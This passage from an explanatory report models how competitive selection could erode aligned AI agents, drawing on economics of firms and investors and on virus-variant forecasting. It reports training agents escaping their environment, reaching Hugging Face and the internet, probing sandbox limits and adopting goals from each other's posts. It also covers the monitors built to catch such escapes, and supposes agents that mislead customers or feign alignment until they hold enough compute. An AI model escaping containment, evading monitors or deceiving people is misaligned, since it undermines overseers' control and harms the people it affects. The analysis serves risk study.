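Detection therefore took almost ten weeks from the first note and about eight from when staff first saw the behaviour. Hugging Face responded faster to the attack itself. *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* (Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal) reports that Hugging Face ended the intrusion two days after detecting it, but that OpenAI confirmed its role only about ten days after the attack began.

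OpenAI says it has since become much faster. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the company replayed the July activity through its new monitors, which would have raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. When a model in training reached the internet in September, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* adds that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, and that it can now halt a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order.

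These alarms respond to an event, such as an agent reaching a network it should not reach. A slow rise in the share of agents that mislead customers would involve no such event, so the minutes in these examples are weak evidence of how soon anyone would notice it.

Changes to company rules took weeks to months. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21. On August 18, it announced a rewrite of its Preparedness Framework, which sets its safeguards for dangerous capabilities (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). On October 29, it published a new version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports OpenAI's statement that current models do not yet fully reflect the new version. By November 18, four months after the disclosure, OpenAI's *Managing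 frontier AI risk* (2026) described new safety reviews at each stage of development and stricter evidence requirements during training, which slow its releases.

Legislation takes years. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the law entered into force in August 2024. Under its timetable, the Commission could enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models from August 2026, about 5.3 years after the proposal.

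### Which settings leave time to act

Suppose aligned agents make up 90 percent of the population when people start to respond, and selection continues unchanged until the response takes effect. The table gives the largest handicap per generation at which aligned agents still have a majority at that point.

| Length of a generation | Response after 4 months | Response after 5.3 years |
|---|---|---|
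| 3 months | 81% | 9.9% |
| 1 month | 42% | 3.4% |
| 1 week | 12% | 0.8% |

A company that changes its practices within four months acts in time if the fitness disadvantage of aligned agents is at most 10 percent, even with weekly generations. A law that takes as long as the AI Act comes in time for nearly all of that range if generations last three months, but only for disadvantages below 3.4 percent if they last one month. At a disadvantage of 5 percent per week, only about seven in a million agents would still be aligned by the time the regulator could act.

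Late detection narrows these margins. If people start to respond only after the aligned share has fallen to 70 percent, the limit for a law with quarterly generations drops from 9.9 to 3.9 percent.

A response by one company can also increase the handicap it is meant to counter. Constantin says OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent compute overhead. If that applied to all of a careful developer's compute and rivals had no similar overhead, the developer's fitness would be 17 percent lower, and its lineages would fall from 90 to 10 percent of the population in 24 generations, or six years at three months per generation. Rules that bind every developer avoid this, but they take longer to make.

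Values can change much faster through training or copying than through competition. With weekly generations, the self-directed search in Lo and Zhao's comparison of three forms of inheritance would take about six weeks to adapt, while selection alone would take nearly three years. OpenAI took longer than six weeks to recognise what its agents were doing. When it reviewed the training run behind the main model in the July incident, it found that attempts to probe the limits of the test environment had become more frequent during the run. Once the message board existed, agents took on goals from one another's posts, so behaviour spread without any copying of models.

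A late response can repair more if people still control which agents run. While they do, a developer can put a stored, better-behaved model back into service within one generation, even if its share has fallen almost to zero. After decoupling, aligned lineages have to grow back. If they lose 5 percent per generation for 50 generations and people then help them enough to give them a 1 percent advantage, they need about 255 generations to recover. At three months per generation, reversing 12.5 years of decline would take about 64 years.

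## Checking the reasoning against selection among firms and investors

Economists have argued since the 1950s over the market selection hypothesis, the claim that competition leaves only firms that maximise profit and investors who judge risks correctly. The hypothesis relies on the same reasoning as the models of AI agents. Economists have worked out mathematically the conditions under which it holds, and they can compare it with decades of data on firms.

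### Friedman's claim and the objections

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, proposed a modest version of the selection argument, in which firms survive if they make a profit, whether through reasoning or luck. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they picked at random, with petrol stations on only one. An economist who knows where the stations are can predict which road will still have traffic, even though no traveller chose it for its petrol. Firms need only beat their actual rivals, so the survivors may be far from the best possible.

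In 1953, Milton Friedman made the stronger claim that economists could assume firms maximise profit, even if no manager tries to. He argued that firms that happen to behave like well-informed profit maximisers prosper and expand, while the others shrink unless someone gives them money.

Sidney Winter tested Friedman's claim in his 1964 dissertation with simple models of an evolving industry. According to his later account, *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (Winter, 2016), the result depended on several assumptions that Friedman had not mentioned. Winter and Richard Nelson built a model in which the claim holds, but only with fixed prices, the same technology for every firm, and firms that grow by reinvesting their profits. They also pointed out that the most profitable rule of behaviour may change when market conditions do.

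*Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) models an economy in which prices respond to what firms produce. Only profit maximisers keep any capital in the long run, as Friedman expected. But as they grow, prices shift and change which of them earns the most, so the economy can cycle forever and waste resources. Correctly predicting which type of firm wins is therefore not enough to tell how well the economy serves people.

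Maximising profit may not be the best way to survive. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes a result by Dutta and Radner about firms that maximise the expected value of their dividends. Such a firm pays out everything above a certain reserve, so a long enough run of losses bankrupts it.

Schaffer's *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* shows that when there are few competitors, a firm with market power may gain on its rivals by giving up some profit, if they lose more. Suppose two firms sell a product that costs nothing to make, at a price of 12 minus the total quantity. If each sells 4 units, the price is 4 and each earns 16, and neither can earn more by changing its own quantity. If one firm sells 6 instead, the price falls to 2, and it earns 12 while its rival earns 8. If growth is proportional to profit, the firm selling 6 now grows faster. There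 are few enough leading AI developers for this to matter, so a lineage could gain share because its owner sells it at a price that hurts competitors more than it hurts the owner.

### How accurate investors end up with the wealth

The results for investors are more exact. In an example from Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, either A or B occurs in each period. Traders can buy a security that pays 1 if A occurs and another that pays 1 if B occurs. Each trader saves the same fraction of their wealth and divides it between the two securities in proportion to how likely they think each outcome is.

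The price of each security is then the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth. Let $r_i$ be trader $i$'s share of all wealth and $b_i$ the probability that the trader gave to the outcome that occurred. The new share is

$$r_i(t+1) = r_i(t)\,\frac{b_i}{\sum_j r_j(t)\,b_j}$$

This is the replicator equation, with the probability the trader assigned to the actual outcome in place of fitness and the price of the winning security in place of average fitness. Blume and Easley point out that it is also Bayes' rule, which statisticians use to update the probabilities of competing hypotheses, so they describe the market as a Bayesian learner.

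Suppose the true probability of A is 50 percent. One trader believes this and another believes 60 percent. Whenever A occurs, the second trader's wealth relative to the first's is multiplied by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and whenever B occurs, by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The average change in the log of this ratio is

$$\tfrac12\ln 1.2 + \tfrac12\ln 0.8 \approx -0.0204$$

so the ratio typically halves every $0.693/0.0204 \approx 34$ periods. A trader who believes 55 percent takes 138 periods to lose half their relative wealth, and one who believes 70 percent takes eight. Selection therefore removes large errors quickly and small ones very slowly.

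Luck also hides the trend for a long time. After 34 periods, the mistaken trader is still ahead in 30 percent of histories. The trend takes nearly 400 periods to become twice as large as the typical random swing. A period is the time between bets that settle, so 34 periods could be a month of trading or 34 years.

### When mistaken investors survive

The result requires equally patient traders. A trader's discount factor $\beta$ is the weight they give to consumption one period later relative to consumption now, so patient traders have a higher $\beta$ and save more. For economies with a bounded total income, Blume and Easley define a survival index

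$$\ln\beta_i - I_i$$

where $I_i$ is the average log loss from mistaken beliefs, 0.0204 in the example. Any trader whose index is below the highest one eventually loses everything. If the accurate trader has a discount factor of 0.95 and the mistaken one 0.98, the mistaken one has the higher index (−0.041 against −0.051). That trader's relative wealth doubles about every 65 periods, and the price of A ends up at 0.60 although the true probability is 0.50. Blume and Easley warn that their conclusions may fail if total income grows too quickly, a condition that an economy with rapidly multiplying AI agents might well violate.

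Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, found that when traders are equally patient and some have correct beliefs, only those with correct beliefs survive. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this to a broad class of economies with complete markets, in which traders can buy or sell a claim on every possible outcome. In these economies, traders' tastes, including their attitude to risk, have no effect on who survives. This is the closest economics comes to proving that final goals are neutral. But the traders all want to consume the same good and differ only in how they value it, so the proof does not cover an agent that spends its wealth on helping others.

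When markets are incomplete, tastes matter again and the selection hypothesis can fail. Suppose some traders are irrationally optimistic about an asset and bid up its price. Rational traders may then find it best to consume more now and save less, which lets the optimists come to own the economy.

Irrational investors can also keep inefficient firms in business. When Blume and Easley add a capital market to their 2002 model, they find that such investors may keep funding firms that don't maximise profit, and may even grow richer.

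Even when selection works, it only chooses among the beliefs that are present. Suppose an event has a 50 percent chance of happening, and one trader believes the chance is 60 percent while another believes it is 35 percent. If they have equal wealth, the price is 47.5 percent, close to the truth. Selection favours the first trader, whose belief is more accurate, and the price moves to 60 percent. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* makes the same criticism, that selecting the most accurate trader loses the benefit of averaging opposite biases.

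### How selection works among real firms

Economists measure selection among firms by splitting an industry's productivity growth into parts. One part comes from output moving to plants that were already more productive than average. Another comes from improvements within plants. A third, the cross term, is positive when plants that improve also gain share. In the Price equation, the first part is the selection term for surviving plants, and the other two make up the transmission term. Plant closures also count as selection, but new plants need a separate term because they have no parent.

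Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, applied such a split to US manufacturing between 1977 and 1987. Improvements within plants accounted for about half the growth in productivity, the cross term for a third, and the replacement of closing plants by new ones for a quarter. The contribution from output moving to plants that were already better was slightly negative. It becomes slightly positive in a variant that averages the starting and final shares, so the estimate depends partly on the accounting method. In both versions, most of the growth came from plants that changed, and competition worked largely through entry and exit.

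Profit is also only a proxy for productivity. Suppose that, with the same inputs, one plant makes 100 units and sells them for \$1 each, while another makes 90 and sells them for \$1.20. The less efficient plant earns \$108, and the other earns \$100. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, studied industries where they could observe prices and quantities separately. They found that selection acted on profitability, which depended on customer demand as well as efficiency. Because efficient producers tended to charge less, studies that measured productivity by revenue had understated how much both factors helped producers survive.

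Badly run firms can last for decades. *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries* (Bloom and Van Reenen, 2007) surveyed 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. Better-managed firms were more productive and more likely to survive, but many poorly managed ones remained. Poor management was more common where competition was weak or where families had passed control to the eldest son.

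Other research suggests why selection can be slow or misdirected. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes simulations by Carroll and Harrison, calibrated to earlier empirical studies, in which competition took a very long time to settle and weaker strategies often survived if they became established early. It also describes a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens in which luck persists and is occasionally extreme. In this model, outstanding results come to reflect luck more than skill over time, and selection can favour less skilled organisations.

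A firm's age is weak evidence of its quality because some firms can survive for a long time by chance. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, and each pair stops once its players have won equally often. At one toss a second for eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs are still playing after ten years.

### Machines that build machines

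Ely and Szentes ask whether market prices can stop the self-copying machines in their model economy from copying themselves too much when owners control only the electricity. The efficient machine builds one copy of itself per round. A rogue variant, perhaps from a copying error, might build 1.1 copies and so make fewer goods for people.

If buyers can read the software, prices can keep rogue machines from spreading. Suppose machines that copy themselves more than once sell for nothing. The owner of a rogue machine would have to pay for electricity to produce worthless copies before getting any goods, so running it that long would lose money. Ely and Szentes prove that such prices keep the efficient economy stable. But if every machine had the same price, owners would run rogue machines as much as the others, and the rogues would spread even if buyers could read the software.

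If buyers cannot read the software, every machine has the same price. Rogue machines get as much electricity as the others and make more copies of themselves. The only stable outcome is an economy in which machines build only machines and people consume nothing.

The main theorem covers the case in between, where buyers see a noisy reading of how many copies a machine made. Ely and Szentes prove that the same catastrophe follows however precise the reading is, as long as it isn't perfect. They assume the worst case for the rogue, in which buyers destroy all its copies whenever its reading is higher than an efficient machine could produce. If a rogue makes $h$ copies and escapes detection with probability $G$, its line grows by at least a factor of $hG$ per round. When it copies itself only slightly too much, the chance of detection is far smaller than the gain from extra copying, so $hG$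 exceeds 1.

The next table assumes that readings can be off by up to 0.1 copies in either direction, with small errors more likely than large ones (a triangular distribution).

| Extra copies per round | Chance of detection | Minimum growth per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.1% | +0.4% |
| 1% | 0.5% | +0.5% |
| 2% | 2% | −0.04% |
| 5% | 12.5% | −8.1% |

Strict buyers can thus eliminate conspicuous rogues but not subtle ones. The theorem does not determine how fast the subtle ones spread. At the minimum growth rate, the fastest-growing rogue in the table needs about 140 rounds to double its numbers relative to the efficient machines, or 35 years if a round lasts three months. If readings were ten times as precise, the fastest one would need about 14,000 rounds, so greater precision slows the spread but does not prevent it.

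The proof also requires the probability of an error to shrink smoothly to zero at the edge of the range. If all errors of up to 0.1 copies were equally likely, even a rogue with 1 percent extra copies would face a 5 percent chance of detection, and buyers who destroyed all copies after a suspicious reading could eliminate it. Buyers in the model also use a single reading and trust every machine whose reading an efficient machine could have produced. Real buyers could detect smaller deviations by averaging readings over a whole lineage.

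### What carries over to AI agents

The firm data support the concern that selection acts on a proxy. An inefficient plant can survive by charging high prices. Similarly, customers and investors reward agents that earn money, and an agent can earn money while harming people who are not its customers.

The evidence that selection among firms is slow is more reassuring, but it may not apply to AI agents. A well-run firm grows slowly because it has to find managers, train staff and build plants, and rivals struggle to imitate its habits. The owner of a successful AI model can run more exact copies wherever there is hardware. New competitors can also appear faster, since adapting an open model takes far less time than building a factory. If selection among firms is slow because copying and entry are slow, badly behaved agents could displace better ones much faster than well-managed firms displace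 badly managed ones. Customers who rarely switch would still slow the process.

AI agents also differ from investors in that they don't own what they earn. A trader's profits automatically increase the trader's next bet, but a developer or customer decides whether to spend an agent's earnings on more copies of it. Owners can therefore stop a profitable agent from spreading, for example by shutting it down if it misleads people. If agents owned their wealth, the survival index would apply to them directly, and markets would select for long time horizons as well as accurate beliefs.

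Agents owned by others can also receive outside support, which Friedman treated as the exception. Funders who accept lower returns can keep aligned agents in business, as irrational investors do for inefficient firms in Blume and Easley's model. If these funders' wealth grows 5 percent less per year than other investors' wealth, their relative wealth halves in about 14 years. A government that pays for aligned agents out of taxes doesn't face this limit as long as voters support the spending.

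## Judging what such a model can forecast

If aligned agents have a fitness disadvantage of 1 percent per generation and a generation lasts a year, their share takes about 437 years to fall from 90 to 10 percent. If the disadvantage is 10 percent and a generation lasts a week, the fall takes about ten months. The larger disadvantage shortens the time by a factor of about 10, and the shorter generation shortens it by a further factor of 52. A week is shorter than any release cycle so far, but with monthly generations and the same 10 percent disadvantage, the fall still takes only three and a half years.

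The forecast is least reliable when the handicap is close to zero. The handicap is the cost minus the reward that aligned agents get from customers and regulators, and both numbers are uncertain. If a researcher estimates the cost at 6 percent and the reward at 4 percent, each give or take a percentage point, the handicap lies between zero and 4 percent. With quarterly generations, the fall takes 27 years at 4 percent and 54 years at 2 percent, and never happens at zero.

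Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not quantitative forecasts, because nobody can yet estimate most of the inputs. In their baseline, only 2.4 percent of parameter combinations gave enough alignment for people to benefit. To test how much their choice of parameter ranges mattered, they moved the ranges in a favourable direction.

| Change to the baseline | Combinations with enough alignment |
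|---|---|
| None | 2.4% |
| People need a smaller aligned share (2–20%, not 10–90%) | 5.5% |
| Human help reaches the right instances more often | 10.4% |
| Shocks are more frequent (1–10%, not 0.1–5%) | 11.9% |
| Alignment costs less (0.5–5%, not 2–50%) | 20.1% |
| All four | 99.7% |

All these figures assume that AI lineages cannot restore themselves after a failure. If they can restore a tenth as much as people can, selection favours no alignment at all in 95 percent of the baseline combinations.

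### Fitness that depends on the competition

The log-odds follow a straight line only if the fitness gap stays constant, but an agent's success often depends on which other agents it meets. Vallier (2025), in *The Theory of Strategic Evolution*, a preprint about agents that choose how many copies of themselves to run, works through a simple case. Type A earns $a$ when it meets another A, type B earns $b$ when it meets another B, and mixed pairs earn nothing. If $x$ is the share of type A, the replicator equation becomes

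$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)\big[(a+b)x - b\big]$$

Type A grows only if its share exceeds $b/(a+b)$. Both uniform populations are stable, and the starting share determines which one results. (Vallier writes that the population moves towards the type with the higher payoff, but that does not follow from his equation.)

Aligned agents could be type A if, like Chassang's norm enforcers, they do well mainly with one another. Let $a$ be 0.3 and $b$ 0.2 per generation, so the threshold is 40 percent. If aligned agents start at 39 percent, their growth rate is only 0.005 below their rivals'. A forecaster who measured that gap and assumed it would stay constant would expect them to take 350 generations to fall to 10 percent. The fall would actually take about 34 generations, because the gap widens towards 0.2 as aligned partners become scarce. If they started at 41 percent, they would take over the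 population. An audit of 1,000 agents could not reliably distinguish the two starting points.

Conversely, a growth advantage that shrinks as a type becomes more common can stop a takeover. Suppose self-directed agents grow 5 percent faster per generation while they are rare, but lose 0.25 percentage points of that lead for every percentage point of the market they hold, because cheated customers become wary. Their lead disappears at a 20 percent share, and the two types coexist. With a constant lead, they would go from 1 to 99 percent of the market in about 184 generations. Viruses face a similar limit. *SARS-CoV-2 evolution on a dynamic immune landscape* calculates a variant's fitness from how many people are still susceptible to it compared with its competitors, which accounts well for when successive variants rose.

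With three types, the shares may never settle. Vallier's example is rock-paper-scissors, in which each type beats one rival and loses to the other. The shares circle around one third each, so someone who observed only part of a cycle could mistake it for a lasting trend. Average fitness stays at zero because the loss from meeting tougher opponents cancels the gain from selection. Vallier proves that average fitness rises if such effects of changing competition stay smaller than the variance in fitness. Chassang's agents could plausibly form such a cycle, with enforcers beating selfish agents, lenient sharers displacing enforcers, and selfish agents exploiting lenient sharers.

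Chance can also determine the outcome. In one set of simulations, Lo and Zhao made the help AI systems receive after a shock depend on the number of people. Once AI is abundant, the human population needs an aligned share of 32 percent to keep growing. In one run, five shocks in the first human generation slowed the growth of the AI population, which gave the human population time to grow, and the aligned share passed 32 percent in the fourth generation. In another run with the same parameters and starting point, only one shock occurred. AI systems multiplied faster, the aligned share fell to zero and the human population shrank towards zero. Across 1,000 sequences of shocks, people came out ahead within ten human generations 52 percent of the time.

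These simulations assume that the AI population always has the aligned share that selection currently favours. In Lo and Zhao's calculation of what happens after human control ends, the population typically needed 12 to 45 human generations to get close to that share, longer than the whole race. They acknowledge that such delays could change the outcome.

### Conditions that change during the forecast

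Even a small trend in the handicap matters more than its starting value. In a population that is 90 percent aligned, with quarterly generations and a constant 1 percent handicap, aligned agents lose their majority after 219 generations, or 55 years. If the handicap starts at 1 percent but grows by 2 percent of its value each generation, perhaps because more capable agents find more ways to profit from misconduct, they lose it after about 85 generations, or 21 years. If the handicap shrinks at the same rate, the aligned share never falls below 84 percent. No data set is long enough to show which of these cases applies.

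The replicator equation also averages over many separate choices. Vallier derives it from $N$ agents who compare payoffs in pairs and copy the more successful one, with random deviations of order $1/\sqrt N$. These deviations are about a tenth of a percentage point for a million customers and about 45 points for five developers. These are only orders of magnitude, but they show that the equation can describe customers much better than it describes the companies that decide which models exist.

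Agents may also respond to selection itself. Harris calls his model extremely simplified and says it omits strategic interaction between lineages, coalitions, and any response of AI systems and people to each other, among other things. Lo and Zhao add that capable systems might anticipate selection or influence the institutions that evaluate them. Suppose a lineage behaves exactly like an aligned one until it holds 30 percent of all compute, then puts everything into its own growth. Until then its measured fitness difference is zero, so a regression on past shares would forecast no change. A regulator who acts on an alarming forecast may also prevent the predicted outcome, making it impossible to tell whether the forecast would have been right without the intervention.

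Harris's family tree and the other models that follow separate lineages do not allow lineages to merge. Suppose two lineages start with equal shares and rates of aligned behaviour of 90 and 30 percent, and the more aligned one has 5 percent lower fitness. If they stay separate, the average rate falls from 60 towards 30 percent. Suppose developers instead train on one another's outputs, so that each lineage moves a tenth of the way to the population average every generation. If the fitness gap shrinks along with the difference in behaviour, the average settles at about 56 percent.

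A single number for alignment can hide changes. If agents' honesty towards customers rises from 70 to 90 percent of cases while their fair treatment of outsiders falls from 70 to 50 percent, an index that averages the two stays at 70. A model built on that index would forecast no change.

### The forecasting record with viruses

Epidemiologists use the same mathematics to forecast which virus variants will spread, and they can check the results within weeks. *Fitness models provide accurate short-term forecasts of SARS-CoV-2 variant frequency* (Abousamra, Figgins and Bedford, 2024) tested several models on eight countries in 2022, using only the data available on each forecast date. The simplest model gives every variant a fixed growth advantage, which produces the straight line in log-odds. The paper compared this model with a naive forecast that carries the latest observed shares forward.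 The errors below are in percentage points, for forecasts 30 days ahead.

| Country | Mean error, naive | Mean error, fixed advantage | Median error, fixed advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 13.1 | 6.3 | 0.7 |
| United Kingdom | 13.9 | 5.8 | 0.7 |
| South Africa | 21.4 | 7.0 | 1.6 |
| Vietnam | 33.2 | 11.6 | 1.1 |

The model's mean error was about half that of the naive forecast, or less. Its mean error was much larger than its median error because most forecasts were very accurate and a few were badly wrong. Errors were largest for newly emerging variants, whose estimated advantage changed sharply in the first one to three weeks.

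Other studies found the same weakness. *Predicting the Trajectory of Replacements of SARS-CoV-2 Variants Using Relative Reproduction Numbers* reconstructed forecasts of how Delta replaced Alpha in 2021. Forecasts made when Delta made up 5 or 10 percent of cases overestimated its later share, while those from 15 percent onwards fitted well. *Integrating genomic epidemiology and deep mutational scanning data for prevalence forecasting* reports that accuracy fell when XBB.1.5 and JN.1 appeared, two variants with many new mutations.

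Influenza forecasters have to look much further ahead, because the World Health Organization chooses vaccine strains about 12 months before the season's peak. Huddleston and Bedford (2025) predicted the future shares of clades, which are groups of related strains, by multiplying each strain's current share by its estimated fitness (*Timely vaccine strain selection and genomic surveillance improve evolutionary forecast accuracy*). Most errors were below 30 percentage points, but some reached 80. Average errors improved only when the horizon was shorter than nine months. Some of the error arose because sequences reached the public database about three months after sampling, a delay that alone put estimates of large clades' current shares off by up to 29 points. *Integrating genotypes and phenotypes improves long-term forecasts of seasonal influenza A/H3N2 evolution* reports that a model that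 predicts no change over a year can often pick a representative strain, although it cannot forecast clade frequencies.

Forecasting AI values is harder than forecasting virus variants. Abousamra and colleagues found that about 1,000 viral sequences a week were enough for accurate forecasts, and researchers can tell the variant from the sequence. They have usage counts for AI models on at least one routing service, but no comparable way to tell which models are aligned. New model families also appear every few weeks, and the virus forecasts failed on new variants.

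The forecast horizons also differ. If one infection causes the next about three days later, an epidemic goes through about ten generations in 30 days and 120 in a year. Ten generations of AI agents, at three months each, would take two and a half years. By this rough comparison, a forecast of the share of aligned agents two or three years ahead might be reasonable once someone can measure that share, but a forecast for 2075 would have no such record to support it.

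### What a simple model can do

A model that cannot predict when something will happen may still be worth building because it can make assumptions explicit. Hendrycks's verbal argument that competition favours selfish AI systems leaves its assumptions implicit, so critics have to guess which of them matter. Harris states that his result on rising fitness requires an upper limit on fitness and locked copies of every program. Anyone who relies on the result therefore knows to ask whether developers keep old versions running and whether customers keep using them.

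Models can also show what to measure. Of the four ranges that Lo and Zhao changed, the cost of alignment made the largest difference, and adding a 20 percent reward for aligned agents in normal times helped even more. Market estimates of that cost and of the rewards aligned agents receive would therefore be especially valuable. The test is only a rough guide, because its results depend partly on how far Lo and Zhao moved each range. There is no usable record of shocks yet, but people could start recording near misses now.

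Readers may mistake exact figures for knowledge that nobody has. Lo and Zhao's 2.4 percent chance of coexistence and 52 percent chance that humanity survives apply to illustrative parameter values, not to the real world. Formal presentation also doesn't guarantee correct reasoning. Vallier's preprint contains dozens of theorems, including one on the impossibility of alignment, yet it misdescribes the outcome of its own two-type example.

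This objection is strongest against forecasts of dates and probabilities. It is much weaker against conditional results. For example, in Lo and Zhao's model, rewards shared equally by all AI systems cannot favour aligned ones at any cost above zero. Verbal forecasts are no safer, because a confident essay can mislead as easily as an equation and is harder to check.

### Questions to ask about a forecast

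1. How long is a generation, and does the handicap apply per generation or per year?
2. Where does the handicap come from, and does its plausible range include zero?
3. Does the forecast let the handicap change as shares shift and AI systems become more capable?
4. How many independent lineages and decision-makers are there, and does the forecast give a range of outcomes or a single line?
5. What counts as aligned, who measured it, and could agents have behaved differently during the test?
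6. What happens if new models enter, or if developers train on one another's outputs?
7. Has the same method beaten a forecast of no change over a few months?
8. Which observation in the next year would show that the forecast is wrong?
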